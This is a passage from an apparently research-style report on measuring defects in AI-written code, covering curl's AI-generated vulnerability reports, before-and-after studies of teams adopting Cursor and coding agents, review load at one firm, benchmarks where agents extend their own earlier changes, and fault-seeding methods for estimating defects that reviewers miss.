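The record gets worse even in the last column, where the code is twice as good. Counting defects by the year of discovery increases the distortion. If the 2026 tools also find 30 old defects in the 2025 code, the 2026 count in the middle column rises to 80.

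The open-source project curl, which transfers data over the internet, went through such a change. For much of 2025 it received a flood of worthless AI-written security reports. By the time curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities, fewer than 5% of reports described real ones, according to Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) in *Copilot or Culprit?*. Some AI reports were useful even then. Daniel Stenberg (2025), who founded curl and still leads it, wrote in *Daniel's week, October 17, 2025* that his team had worked through 809 possible issues from two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and had confirmed and fixed about 15% of them.

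The worthless reports then stopped. Curl closed the bounty on 1 February 2026 and returned to HackerOne, its earlier reporting platform, in March. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that nearly every report now involved AI, that most were very good, and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15% to 16%, at or above its 2024 level. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate.

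These figures allow a rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities curl confirmed per 100 reports it received in 2024. The 2025 row assumes the lowest confirmation rate applied all year, so it probably understates the number.

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed | Vulnerabilities confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | about 15% | about 15 |
| 2025 | 200 to 250 | below 5% | fewer than 13 |
| Spring 2026 | 400 to 500 | 15% to 16% | 60 to 80 |

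Confirmed vulnerabilities in curl rose at least fourfold between 2024 and 2026, but it is very unlikely that its code became four times as bad. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that AI tools tend to find problems no user has run into, so many of these faults might otherwise have stayed hidden. In April 2026 he expected about 50 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year, and by November there were 81.

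Changes in how the project handled reports also affected the count. Curl's maintainers took July 2026 off and accepted no vulnerability reports that month (Stenberg, 2026), so a monthly chart of reports would fall to zero for reasons unrelated to the code. Later that year, they gradually raised the threshold for the lowest severity level, so some problems that would once have counted as vulnerabilities were treated as ordinary bugs.

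In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl in a single email. The maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that 3 were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it described. About 11% of the reports were correct if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if ordinary bugs count too. The same scanner had earlier found a flaw that Stenberg calls one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, because a malicious server could, in rare conditions, run its own code on a user's machine.

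Similar changes have occurred in other projects. *Copilot or Culprit?* covers 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and finds that the share with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers had ruled on, the share judged valid rose by about 5 percentage points a quarter. A count of confirmed bugs over these years therefore reflects better searching as well as any change in the code.

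One way to correct for this is to compare AI-written and human code of the same age in the same repository. More searching raises both counts, so their ratio should stay about the same unless the tools are better at finding mistakes in one kind of code. Another way is to run one fixed version of a scanner, with the same computing budget, on code from each year as it stood six months after the merge. But the scanner's model may have been trained on the fixes that projects later published for older faults, much as coding agents memorised SWE-bench. It would then find a larger share of the faults in old code, which would make new code look better than it was.

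## Defects before and after teams adopt AI coding tools

Comparing AI-written code with human-written code requires knowing which is which. Researchers can avoid labelling every change by comparing the defect record of a whole project or company before and after it adopts an AI tool. This also captures indirect effects, such as reviewers having less time for human-written code.

### How difference-in-differences works

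Projects change for many reasons, so a plain before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with changes that would have happened anyway. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in similar projects that did not adopt the tool. An invented example with warnings from a code checker shows the calculation:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopt the tool | 100 | 150 | +50 |
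| Similar projects that do not | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +30 |

Only the extra 30 warnings count as the effect of the tool. Most of the studies below use ratios instead. In the example, the adopters have 150/120 = 1.25 times as many warnings as expected, an effect of 25%.

The comparison relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had adopted the tool, even if they started at different levels. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened, so they check whether the groups moved together in the months before adoption. Even if they did, the assumption can still be wrong. For example, a team might adopt an AI tool because it is about to build a large new feature, which would have added code and warnings without the tool too.

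Real projects also adopt tools in different months. Older regression methods use early adopters as a comparison group for late ones, even though the tool has already affected the early adopters. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) compared methods on simulated data where the true effects were known. An older method underestimated the effects by 8% to 16%, and plain before-and-after comparisons overstated them. Newer methods designed for staggered adoption recovered the true effects.

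### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) identified 806 GitHub repositories that had at least 10 stars and contained a Cursor configuration file. It used the date the file first appeared as each repository's adoption date. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

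To find similar projects, the researchers estimated each repository's probability of adopting Cursor from its age and its earlier activity, including monthly figures for the previous six months. They matched each adopter with three repositories that had a similar probability, used the same main programming language and never adopted Cursor. Some adopters shared a match, which left 1,380 comparison repositories.

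The researchers then followed both groups from January 2024 to August 2025. They ran SonarQube, a static-analysis tool, on each month's code to count warnings and measure cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. They fitted a model of how each measure normally changes over time, using only months without Cursor. They then used the model to predict the adopters' later values and compared these predictions with the actual values.

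In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed high. The table shows the average effects from the main method, named after Borusyak and colleagues, and from two alternatives in the paper's appendix.

| Measure | Main method | Older regression (two-way fixed effects) | Callaway and Sant'Anna's method |
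|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% (not significant) | +18% | −1% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +83% | +54% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | −10% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +26% | −4% (not significant) |

The third method, also designed for staggered adoption, shows no rise in warnings or complexity. He and colleagues suggest that it has too little statistical power, because it estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and many of these groups have fewer than 100 repositories. But low power doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since the method's 95% interval for warnings runs from about −30% to +14%, which excludes the main estimate of +30%. The methods also adjust differently for changes after adoption. The researchers advise caution about the quality results.

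Even if the rise in warnings is real, it may come from growth in the code base. A further model follows each project from month to month, adjusting for its size and previous warnings. In that model, Cursor has no significant effect on warnings, though it still raises complexity by about 9%. The researchers conclude that projects using Cursor may not have more problems than other projects would if they grew as fast. But the main analysis also controlled for lines of code, so the two models' results conflict on how much of the rise growth can explain.

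As in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, the warnings are a poor count of hidden defects. SonarQube combines reliability, security and maintainability problems in one total, and some of its warnings are false alarms. Complex code may be harder to review, which could let more defects through later, but complexity isn't itself a defect.

Finally, the matching was imperfect. Before adoption, the Cursor projects averaged 1,076 pull requests and the comparison projects 266. The method allows for different starting levels, but projects this different may also have had different plans. However, the quality effects were larger where Cursor users made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused them.

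### The same test for coding agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied this design to repositories that began receiving pull requests from coding agents, mostly in mid-2025. It separated 401 repositories with no trace of earlier AI code editor use from 117 that already used one.

| Measure | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
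| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

The second group's code became more complex even though its output did not rise, so faster production cannot easily explain the change. But this group provides weaker evidence than the first. It has only 73 comparison repositories, and its code was already significantly more complex than expected two months before the first agent pull request. In some months, the matching model also separated future adopters from other projects almost perfectly, which suggests that close matches were scarce.

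*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same repositories according to whether they contained files that configure AI tools, such as coding rules for the agent. Among repositories with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% in those without such files and by 27% in those with them. The increase in warnings was 1.7 times as large without the files. Disciplined teams may be more likely to write these files, so the result doesn't show that adding one would help. It does suggest that the average effect hides large differences between teams.

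Warnings rose by 30% after the adoption of Cursor and by 18% after the later adoption of agents. The smaller rise is not evidence that newer tools do less harm, because the samples and tools differ and, given the published standard errors, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

### A company that set out to double its output

None of these open-source studies measured how much time people spent on review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized software firm, comes closer to doing so. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The paper has the same lead author as the Cursor study. The firm supplied the data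 but took no part in the analysis.

Output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after their first use of an AI tool, with colleagues as the comparison group. They estimate that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by about 1.46. This estimate is uncertain, but reviewers had to handle the full increase in pull requests whatever its cause.

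The number of developers also grew, so the company's total volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its baseline, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its baseline. The load per reviewer therefore doubled. The last two rows of the table, which combine the volumes with the review shares, are approximate because the starting figures may not all refer to the same months.

| | Start | End |
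|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (start = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers (start = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests without human review, calculated | 11 | 99 |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's comment, calculated | 39 | 65 |

The number of pull requests that went without human review rose about ninefold. Reviewers commented on more pull requests in total, but not nearly enough to keep up. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

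Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to receive a human review. For the same author and month, and allowing for size, they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision. That delay includes waiting time, so it doesn't show that anyone spent 20% longer reading. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label, and the decline in human review affected the whole company.

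Other organisations also show signs of lighter review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. Among pull requests without traces of AI, the share formally reviewed by another person stayed near 80%. Among those with traces of AI, it was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, so it may be due more to who uses AI than to how colleagues treat AI-written code. But human comments per thousand lines did decline.

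### Why the revert rate can stay flat

Lighter review should let more defects through, and some of these should lead to reverts. At the company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. They read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

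A flat revert rate still means more reverts when output grows. Suppose 2% of a developer's pull requests are reverts. If the developer's output grows to 2.09 times what it was, from 100 pull requests to 209, reverts rise from 2 to a little over 4. At 3.1 times the volume across the company, a constant rate produces about three times as many reverts.

The actual increase was smaller. The researchers estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests per developer by a factor of 1.8, so reverts per pull request fell by about a fifth.

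A revert happens only if a defect gets past review, somebody notices it, and the team decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. If all reverts respond to escaped defects, with at most one per defect, then

revert rate = escape rate × share of escaped defects noticed × share of noticed defects that lead to a revert.

An invented example shows how the revert rate can stay flat while the code gets worse:

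| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Escaped defects | 60 | 200 |
| Escape rate | 6% | 10% |
| Share noticed | 50% | 30% |
| Defects noticed | 30 | 60 |
| Noticed defects that lead to a revert | 40% | 40% |
| Reverts | 12 | 24 |
| Revert rate | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The share of defects that people notice could fall because fewer people read the code, or because each feature gets less use when there are more features. The share that lead to a revert could also fall, since an AI tool makes it quick to write a fix instead of reverting. Either change would lower the revert rate even if the code had not improved.

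The company's bug-fix records are compatible with a shift from reverting faulty changes to repairing them. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, and their share of all pull requests rose from about 14% to 20%. Developers may have been repairing new defects or finally finding time for old ones. The researchers identified fixes by their titles, which AI tools write in a more regular form, so part of the increase may come from fixes being easier to identify.

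To look for new defects, He and colleagues checked whether the author of a merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests than after others. But these developers also opened new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been generally busier. After a formal adjustment, the difference between the two was 0.3 points and could easily be chance.

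The check is weak. On average, 45.5% of pull requests were followed by such a fix, far too many for every fix to plausibly be a repair of the pull request it followed. The company's data did not show which files each fix edited, so the researchers could not require the fix and the pull request to share a file, as *Who Finishes the Job?* did. The check also left out fixes by colleagues.

In the company study, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. This means that developers used AI less often to write reverts than to write other pull requests. It doesn't show whether they undid AI-written changes less often.

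### Failures in running software

An incident, a failure in a running service that somebody has to deal with, is closer to what users experience than a revert or a warning. Companies keep their incident records private, and the company study did not include them. Much of the public evidence comes from surveys by DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery.

*State of AI Native Delivery 2026*, from the software vendor Encore, summarises DORA's findings for 2024 and 2025. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, which reflects how often releases fail or need unplanned repairs. In 2025, greater AI use was still associated with lower stability, but it was now also associated with faster delivery.

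These results do not show whether stability got better or worse between the two years. DORA expressed its 2025 effects in standard deviations, according to its lead, Nathen Harvey, in TechTarget. The 7.2% for 2024 therefore has no direct counterpart. The 2025 report drew on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). Respondents can report only the failures they know about, and teams that use more AI may differ in other ways.

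DORA's June 2026 report on the return on AI investment is more relevant to review effort than to incidents. According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), the DORA report warns of an early dip in productivity, partly because developers need extra time to check AI-written code and because testing and approval become bottlenecks.

Automated build and test records provide a larger sample. CircleCI (2026) analysed nearly 28 million runs by more than 22,000 organisations in September 2025. The company sells the service that runs these checks, so it benefits if customers believe they need more of them. The average number of runs per day was 59% higher than a year earlier, but for the median team it was only 4% higher.

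Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored the report, says that only 70.8% of runs on the main branch succeeded, the lowest share in five years. The main branch holds the code that a project has already accepted, so escaped defects probably caused some of the 29.2% that failed. Those defects were no longer hidden once the checks found them. Runs can also fail because of unreliable tests, and a team that adds better tests may see more failures in code of the same quality. The figures don't compare teams that use AI with teams that don't.

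### Defects per change, in total and per hour of review

These results can seem to conflict because they use different denominators. The table groups them by the quantity that each comes closest to measuring.

| Quantity | Closest evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per change | Reverts per pull request at the company | Slightly down |
| Defects per change | Follow-up fixes by the same author at the company | No clear difference |
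| Defects per change | DORA's survey measure of delivery stability | Worse with more AI use in 2024 and 2025 |
| Total defects | Warnings in open-source repositories | Up in most estimates, but not all |
| Total defects | Reverts and bug fixes per developer at the company | Up |
| Defects per hour of review | Reviewer load at the company | Up, if the revert rate stayed flat and each reviewer worked the same hours |

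The company's evidence on defects per change fits the finding by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues that agents and people have similar bug rates. It does not fit *Who Finishes the Job?*, which found a higher repair rate for agents. Total defects are more likely to have risen, because the number of changes grew so much that only a large fall in defects per change could have offset it.

The last row of the table assumes that each reviewer spent as long on reviews as before, because nobody recorded reviewers' hours. On that assumption, total review time rose to 1.5 times its earlier level, and time per pull request fell by about half. With a constant revert rate, reverts per hour of human review would then have roughly doubled (3.1/1.5). This would have happened even if the code and the reviewers' ability to find faults had stayed the same, so the ratio is no substitute for the escape rate at a fixed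 review time.

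## Agents that must build on their own earlier changes

A fault that tests and review miss may appear when somebody next changes the code around it. In a real repository that can take months, and by then it may no longer be possible to trace the fault to the original change. Researchers can shorten the wait by giving an agent a series of tasks in one repository and keeping its code from one task to the next. If later tasks fail more often on the agent's code than on the developers' code, the agent's earlier changes are the likely cause.

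### The same task on two histories

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built the SWE-Maintain benchmark to make this comparison. It contains 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories, and each episode has three tasks taken in order from the project's history. An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once starting from code with the developers' patches for the earlier tasks and once from the code its own earlier work produced. Both attempts use the same instructions, model and hidden tests, and the agent keeps no memory of earlier sessions.

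The comparison would mean little if the tasks in an episode contradicted each other, so the researchers applied the developers' patches in order and kept an episode only if, after each patch, the tests for that task and all earlier ones passed. They made an exception for tests of behaviour the developers later changed on purpose. The tests for 192 of the 300 tasks came from the developers. The researchers wrote the rest from the instructions, and two outside reviewers checked that every test matched a stated requirement.

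The study covers five coding systems, each with two models, and 1,996 pairs of attempts. The middle columns show how often the agents solved the new task. The last column shows the difference when all tests from earlier tasks must also pass.

| System and model | On developers' code | On own code | Difference (points) | Difference if earlier tests must also pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6-Luna | 54.5% | 48.0% | −6.5 | −20.5 |
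| Agentless, GPT-5.6-Luna | 31.0% | 26.0% | −5.0 | −11.0 |
| SE-Agent, GPT-5.6-Luna | 55.0% | 46.5% | −8.5 | −21.0 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6-Luna | 56.0% | 51.0% | −5.0 | −15.5 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6-Luna | 55.0% | 49.5% | −5.5 | −17.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.5% | 45.5% | −6.0 | −13.5 |
| Agentless, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.0% | 7.5% | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| SE-Agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0% | 42.5% | −0.5 | −11.5 |
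| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.0% | 41.5% | −9.5 | −14.5 |

Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks on their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because on the first task, where both attempts start from the same code, the difference was only 1.8 points and in the opposite direction. The gap also grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third, when the code contained two earlier agent changes instead of one.

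### Where the loss comes from

In 68% of the pairs, the agent's code was already failing tests from an earlier task before the new task began. The agents never saw those tests and almost never fixed the faults by accident, so only 1.9% of these attempts ended with all tests passing. They also solved the new task, judged on its own, 7.6 percentage points less often than when they worked on the developers' code.

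The inherited failures closest to hidden defects are the 38% in which the code ran but gave a wrong result. In those cases the agents solved the new task 4.4 points less often. Many of the other failures are not hidden defects. In 28% of all the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change, which developers on any project would notice. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, and some of those may only mean that the agent chose a different name than the developers did.

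One such fault occurred in python_unidiff, a library that reads patches. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. Its code split the text into lines and lost the line-ending characters. The next task was to make the library's main class accept strings as well. The agent found its earlier code, reused the faulty splitting and failed. It solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

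The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's code passed all the earlier tests. Pan and colleagues had 619 such pairs after excluding tasks that the earlier changes had already solved or that the researchers could not check. Agents solved the new task with all tests passing in 57.0% of cases on their own code and 54.3% on the developers' code, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the disadvantage comes from failing tests rather than from code that is harder to maintain.

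These 619 pairs matter most for the hidden-defect gap because the agent's earlier work appeared sound in all of them. The conclusion is a little too firm for the new task alone, where the agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code. The interval runs from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better, so a modest disadvantage remains possible.

### An early choice that caused a failure two tasks later

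In parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash first had to make the code work under Python 3, which no longer has the counting function `xrange`. The developers had solved this for the whole file:

```
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    xrange = range
```

The agent instead replaced `xrange` only in the function the task concerned. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. Code from later in the project's history then used `xrange` in new places. The third task was to accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. The agent solved it when working from the developers' code. When it worked from its own code, 8 of 10 tests failed because `xrange` was undefined in the new places, a problem unrelated to the Sunday change.

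Pan and colleagues regard the agent's change as an incomplete fix. It was narrower than the developers' change, but it was not clearly defective when the agent made it. The developers who wrote the later code knew that `xrange` would work. If the project had merged the agent's version, they would have seen the error the first time they ran their new code under Python 3, and would probably have written `range` instead.

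### A second experiment finds a cost in code that passes its tests

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, reached a different result with tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and two other benchmarks. Their method has four steps:

1. Delete the bodies of the functions that a task concerns, and have a language model describe what they did.
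2. Ask an agent to rewrite the functions from that description.
3. Keep the agent's version only if it passes all the tests of existing behaviour and does not already resolve the benchmark's issue.
4. Have the same agent resolve the issue twice, once on its own version and once on the developers' original code.

Across four models and about 2,560 pairs, the agents resolved roughly 53% of issues when building on the developers' code and 48% when building on their own code. The drop ranged from about 1 percentage point for GPT-5 to about 9 for GLM 4.7, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M2.5 near 5. The models did not all attempt the same tasks, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking them.

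The agent's version was more likely to cause problems if it checked inputs or handled errors differently from the original. In one Go project, the original function stored the time of the latest heartbeat, a signal that a system is still running. The agent's version returned without storing it. The existing tests still passed, so the defect stayed hidden until the agent made its next change, to resolve the issue. The program then reported an empty date and failed the new tests.

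Such clear cases were uncommon. The researchers looked at 262 failures in which the agent had succeeded on the developers' code and its own earlier version behaved differently from the original. A language model traced 54 of them, about 2% of all pairs, to that difference. The cause of most of the others is unknown.

Several differences between the studies could explain why only one found a disadvantage when agents build on their own changes. Patel and colleagues always gave the agent a second task involving functions it had just rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks do not depend on the earlier ones. The models may also have memorized the original code of the SWE-bench projects, which would make the developers' version easier to work on. And if the description in the first step omitted a detail of error handling, the agent had no reliable way to restore it.

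### Success and code quality over many rounds

Other benchmarks follow an agent for longer but have no parallel run on developers' code. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it over 3 to 8 rounds. The researchers tested 15 models on 36 such problems, with 196 rounds in total. The instructions describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the design and must then build on it.

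Each round has core tests, which cover behaviour the instructions state or show, and further hidden tests for errors and less obvious cases. The difference between passing the core tests and passing all the tests for the new requirements is one version of the hidden-defect gap. The middle rows of the table are calculated from the published ratios.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the core tests | 64.6% | 35.5% |
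| Passes all tests for the new requirements | about 26% | about 7% |
| Difference | about 39 points | about 29 points |
| Share of core-passing solutions that fail another test | 60% | 81% |
| Functions with many branches, average per program | 3.6 | 23.7 |

Measured per attempt, the gap narrowed because fewer programs passed the core tests, but the programs that did pass became less trustworthy. The agent's own earlier code may not be the only cause, since later requirements can also be harder. In *SWE-Milestone* (2026), the scores of 12 models fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to 38% on continuous work, but that paper also lacks a comparison that separates the effect of harder tasks from that of inherited faults.

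Code quality in SlopCodeBench also got worse. Erosion, defined as the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions, rose in 77% of runs. Claude Opus 4.7 let one program's main function grow from 38 to 240 lines over eight rounds. Average erosion was 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for 473 human repositories, though a round adds much more to a small program than a typical commit adds to a mature project.

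Erosion nevertheless barely predicts failures; its correlation with success in the next round was −0.02. When the researchers told three GPT models to avoid bloated code, erosion fell by a third or more, but none of the models passed every test in a larger share of rounds. Patel et al. and Pan et al. likewise found that standard complexity measures did not explain why agents failed on their own code.

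In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 20 rounds to bring an old version of a project up to a later one, on average 233 days of development ahead. In each round, one agent read the failing tests and wrote requirements, and another edited the code. Most of the 20 models finished fewer than a quarter of the 100 tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Such breakages became more frequent with each round for 12 models but not for the other 8, which is close to an even split. The agent that read the tests could see these breakages, so they were not hidden defects.

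### Older and newer models

All the models from a given company improved from one release to the next in *SWE-CI*, but its score measures progress towards passing the tests, not faults that the tests miss. SWE-Maintain has only two models, both recent. SlopCodeBench allows a better comparison, because Orlanski and colleagues report core tests and full tests separately:

| Model | Passes core tests | Passes all tests for the new requirements | Difference (points) | Share of core-passing solutions that fail another test |
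|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.7% | 17.3% | 40.4 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 20.9% | 46.4 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8% | 20.9% | 44.9 | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 61% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 60.7% | 26.0% | 34.7 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 23.5% | 39.3 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 38.7 | 58% |

From the oldest to the newest model in each series, the gap per attempt widened by 4 to 5 points, while the share of core-passing solutions that had another fault fell by 2 to 3 points. Both changes are small for a sample of 196 rounds, and each model ran on a different version of its company's software, but the changes follow the same pattern as METR's merge decisions and the *SWE-ABS* regrading. In October 2026, the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which funded the benchmark, listed no models newer than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

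### How much of the gap this method can detect

Once the tasks exist, a paired test needs no human judge, and anyone can repeat it for a new model at the cost of running the agent. Its weakness is that it registers a defect only if the next task happens to run into it. Let *d* be the share of apparently sound changes that contain a hidden defect, *t* the chance that such a defect makes the next task fail, and *s* the agent's success rate on sound code. Then

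loss of success = *s* × *d* × *t*.

Suppose 20% of changes contain a hidden defect, a quarter of those defects make the next task fail, and the agent would otherwise solve 60% of its tasks. Its success rate would fall by only 3 points, to 57%. A drop that small is within the range of SWE-Maintain's result for code that passes its earlier tests, so the result is compatible with a large hidden-defect gap. Longer episodes would give each defect more chances to cause a failure.

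Agents' success rates can also fall for reasons other than defects. Code can be correct but awkward to extend, or it can differ from what later developers expected, as in parse_crontab. Some agent changes made the next task easier, which offsets part of the loss. To count defects, researchers still have to trace each failure to its cause, as Patel's team did with a language model.

Both experiments use the same model for the earlier and later changes, which also complicates comparisons over time. A newer model may be better at working around its own faults, so the loss could shrink even if the model leaves just as many faults behind. Researchers could avoid this by having each new model write the earlier changes and one fixed agent do the later task.

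## Experiments that plant defects for human reviewers to find

Reviewers who report 30 defects in a project may have found 30 out of 31 or 30 out of 300. If researchers have planted known faults (seeded defects) in the code, they can tell exactly which of those faults a reviewer missed.

### Harlan Mills's estimate of the faults that remain

In the 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM used planted faults to estimate how many natural faults, the ones programmers make by accident, a program still contained. Let *S* be the number of planted faults and *s* the number of these that reviewers find. Let *N* be the unknown number of natural faults and *n* the number of these that reviewers find. If reviewers find the same share of both kinds, then

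*s*/*S* = *n*/*N*, so *N* = *n* × *S*/*s*.

Suppose researchers plant 20 faults, and reviewers find 12 of them along with 30 natural ones. The estimated total of natural faults is 30 × 20/12 = 50, which leaves 20 natural faults not yet found.

Cameron (2013) points out in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* that the method works only if the planted faults are representative of the real ones. If reviewers find 60% of the planted faults and 30 natural ones, the formula estimates that there are 50 natural faults, of which 20 remain. But if those 30 are only 30% of the natural faults, there are actually 100, and 70 remain. If reviewers find a share *p* of the planted faults and a share *q* of the *N* natural ones, the formula gives *N* × *q*/*p*, so the code appears safer when the planted faults are easier to find.

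Chance adds further uncertainty. Even if planted and natural faults are equally hard to find, finding 12 of 20 planted faults is compatible with a true detection rate of about 39% to 78%. The number of natural faults could then be between 38 and 78, leaving 8 to 48 undetected.

Sorting faults by kind and making a separate estimate for each removes some of the bias. In this invented example, the totals are the same as before:

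| Kind of fault | Planted | Planted and found | Natural and found | Estimated natural faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 10 | 9 | 18 | 20 |
| Hard to see | 10 | 3 | 12 | 40 |
| Both kinds pooled | 20 | 12 | 30 | 50 |

The separate estimates add up to 60 natural faults, so 30 remain. The pooled estimate was too low because the natural faults included more of the hard kind than the planted ones did.

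### Whether planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* was an early test of Mills's assumption, using 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same job. It created 408 versions of these programs, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Both the planted errors and the programmers' own errors varied widely in how hard they were to find. The two kinds can therefore overlap in difficulty, but a particular set of planted errors may still be much easier or harder to find than the natural errors in a particular program.

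Instead of planting bugs, researchers can use old ones whose location they now know. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 such cases from 98 open-source repositories. Reviewers had caught some of the bugs before the merge, while developers had found the rest afterwards, and the researchers traced these later finds back to the pull requests that introduced them. AI agents then reviewed the original pull requests without being told that they contained a bug.

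The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had found later. Bugs that get past human reviewers seem to be harder for AI reviewers too. If someone planted copies of the bugs caught before the merge and used Mills's formula to count the bugs found later, the estimate would be about a fifth too low (64.2/79.6 = 0.81). The error would probably be larger for human reviewers, because people had already missed all of those later bugs once.

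### Why experiments also need changes without defects

A high detection rate can mislead, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) planted 65 defects in a scientific toolkit and prepared 69 harmless changes as controls. Automated checks stopped some of the defects, and 47 reached an AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol. It rejected 46 of the 47, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 harmless changes. Rejecting changes at random at the rate it rejected harmless ones would have stopped about 27 of the 47 defects.

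Experimenters therefore have to check why a reviewer rejected a change. In the astrophysics experiment, the planted defect was the reason for 44 of the 46 rejections. Reviewers can also name a defect and still accept the change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, although 16 of those reviews named the defect. Such a review counts as a detection if a person reads the comments, because the defect is no longer hidden, but not if software merges whatever the reviewer approves.

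### Change size, file order and reviewers' memory

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review one small change and two larger ones with added defects. Reviewers did significantly better on the small change, according to the summary in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*. Working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind at once, helps reviewers find defects that show only when they compare separate parts of the code. The Django patch that updated `escape()` but not `urlize()` has this kind of defect.

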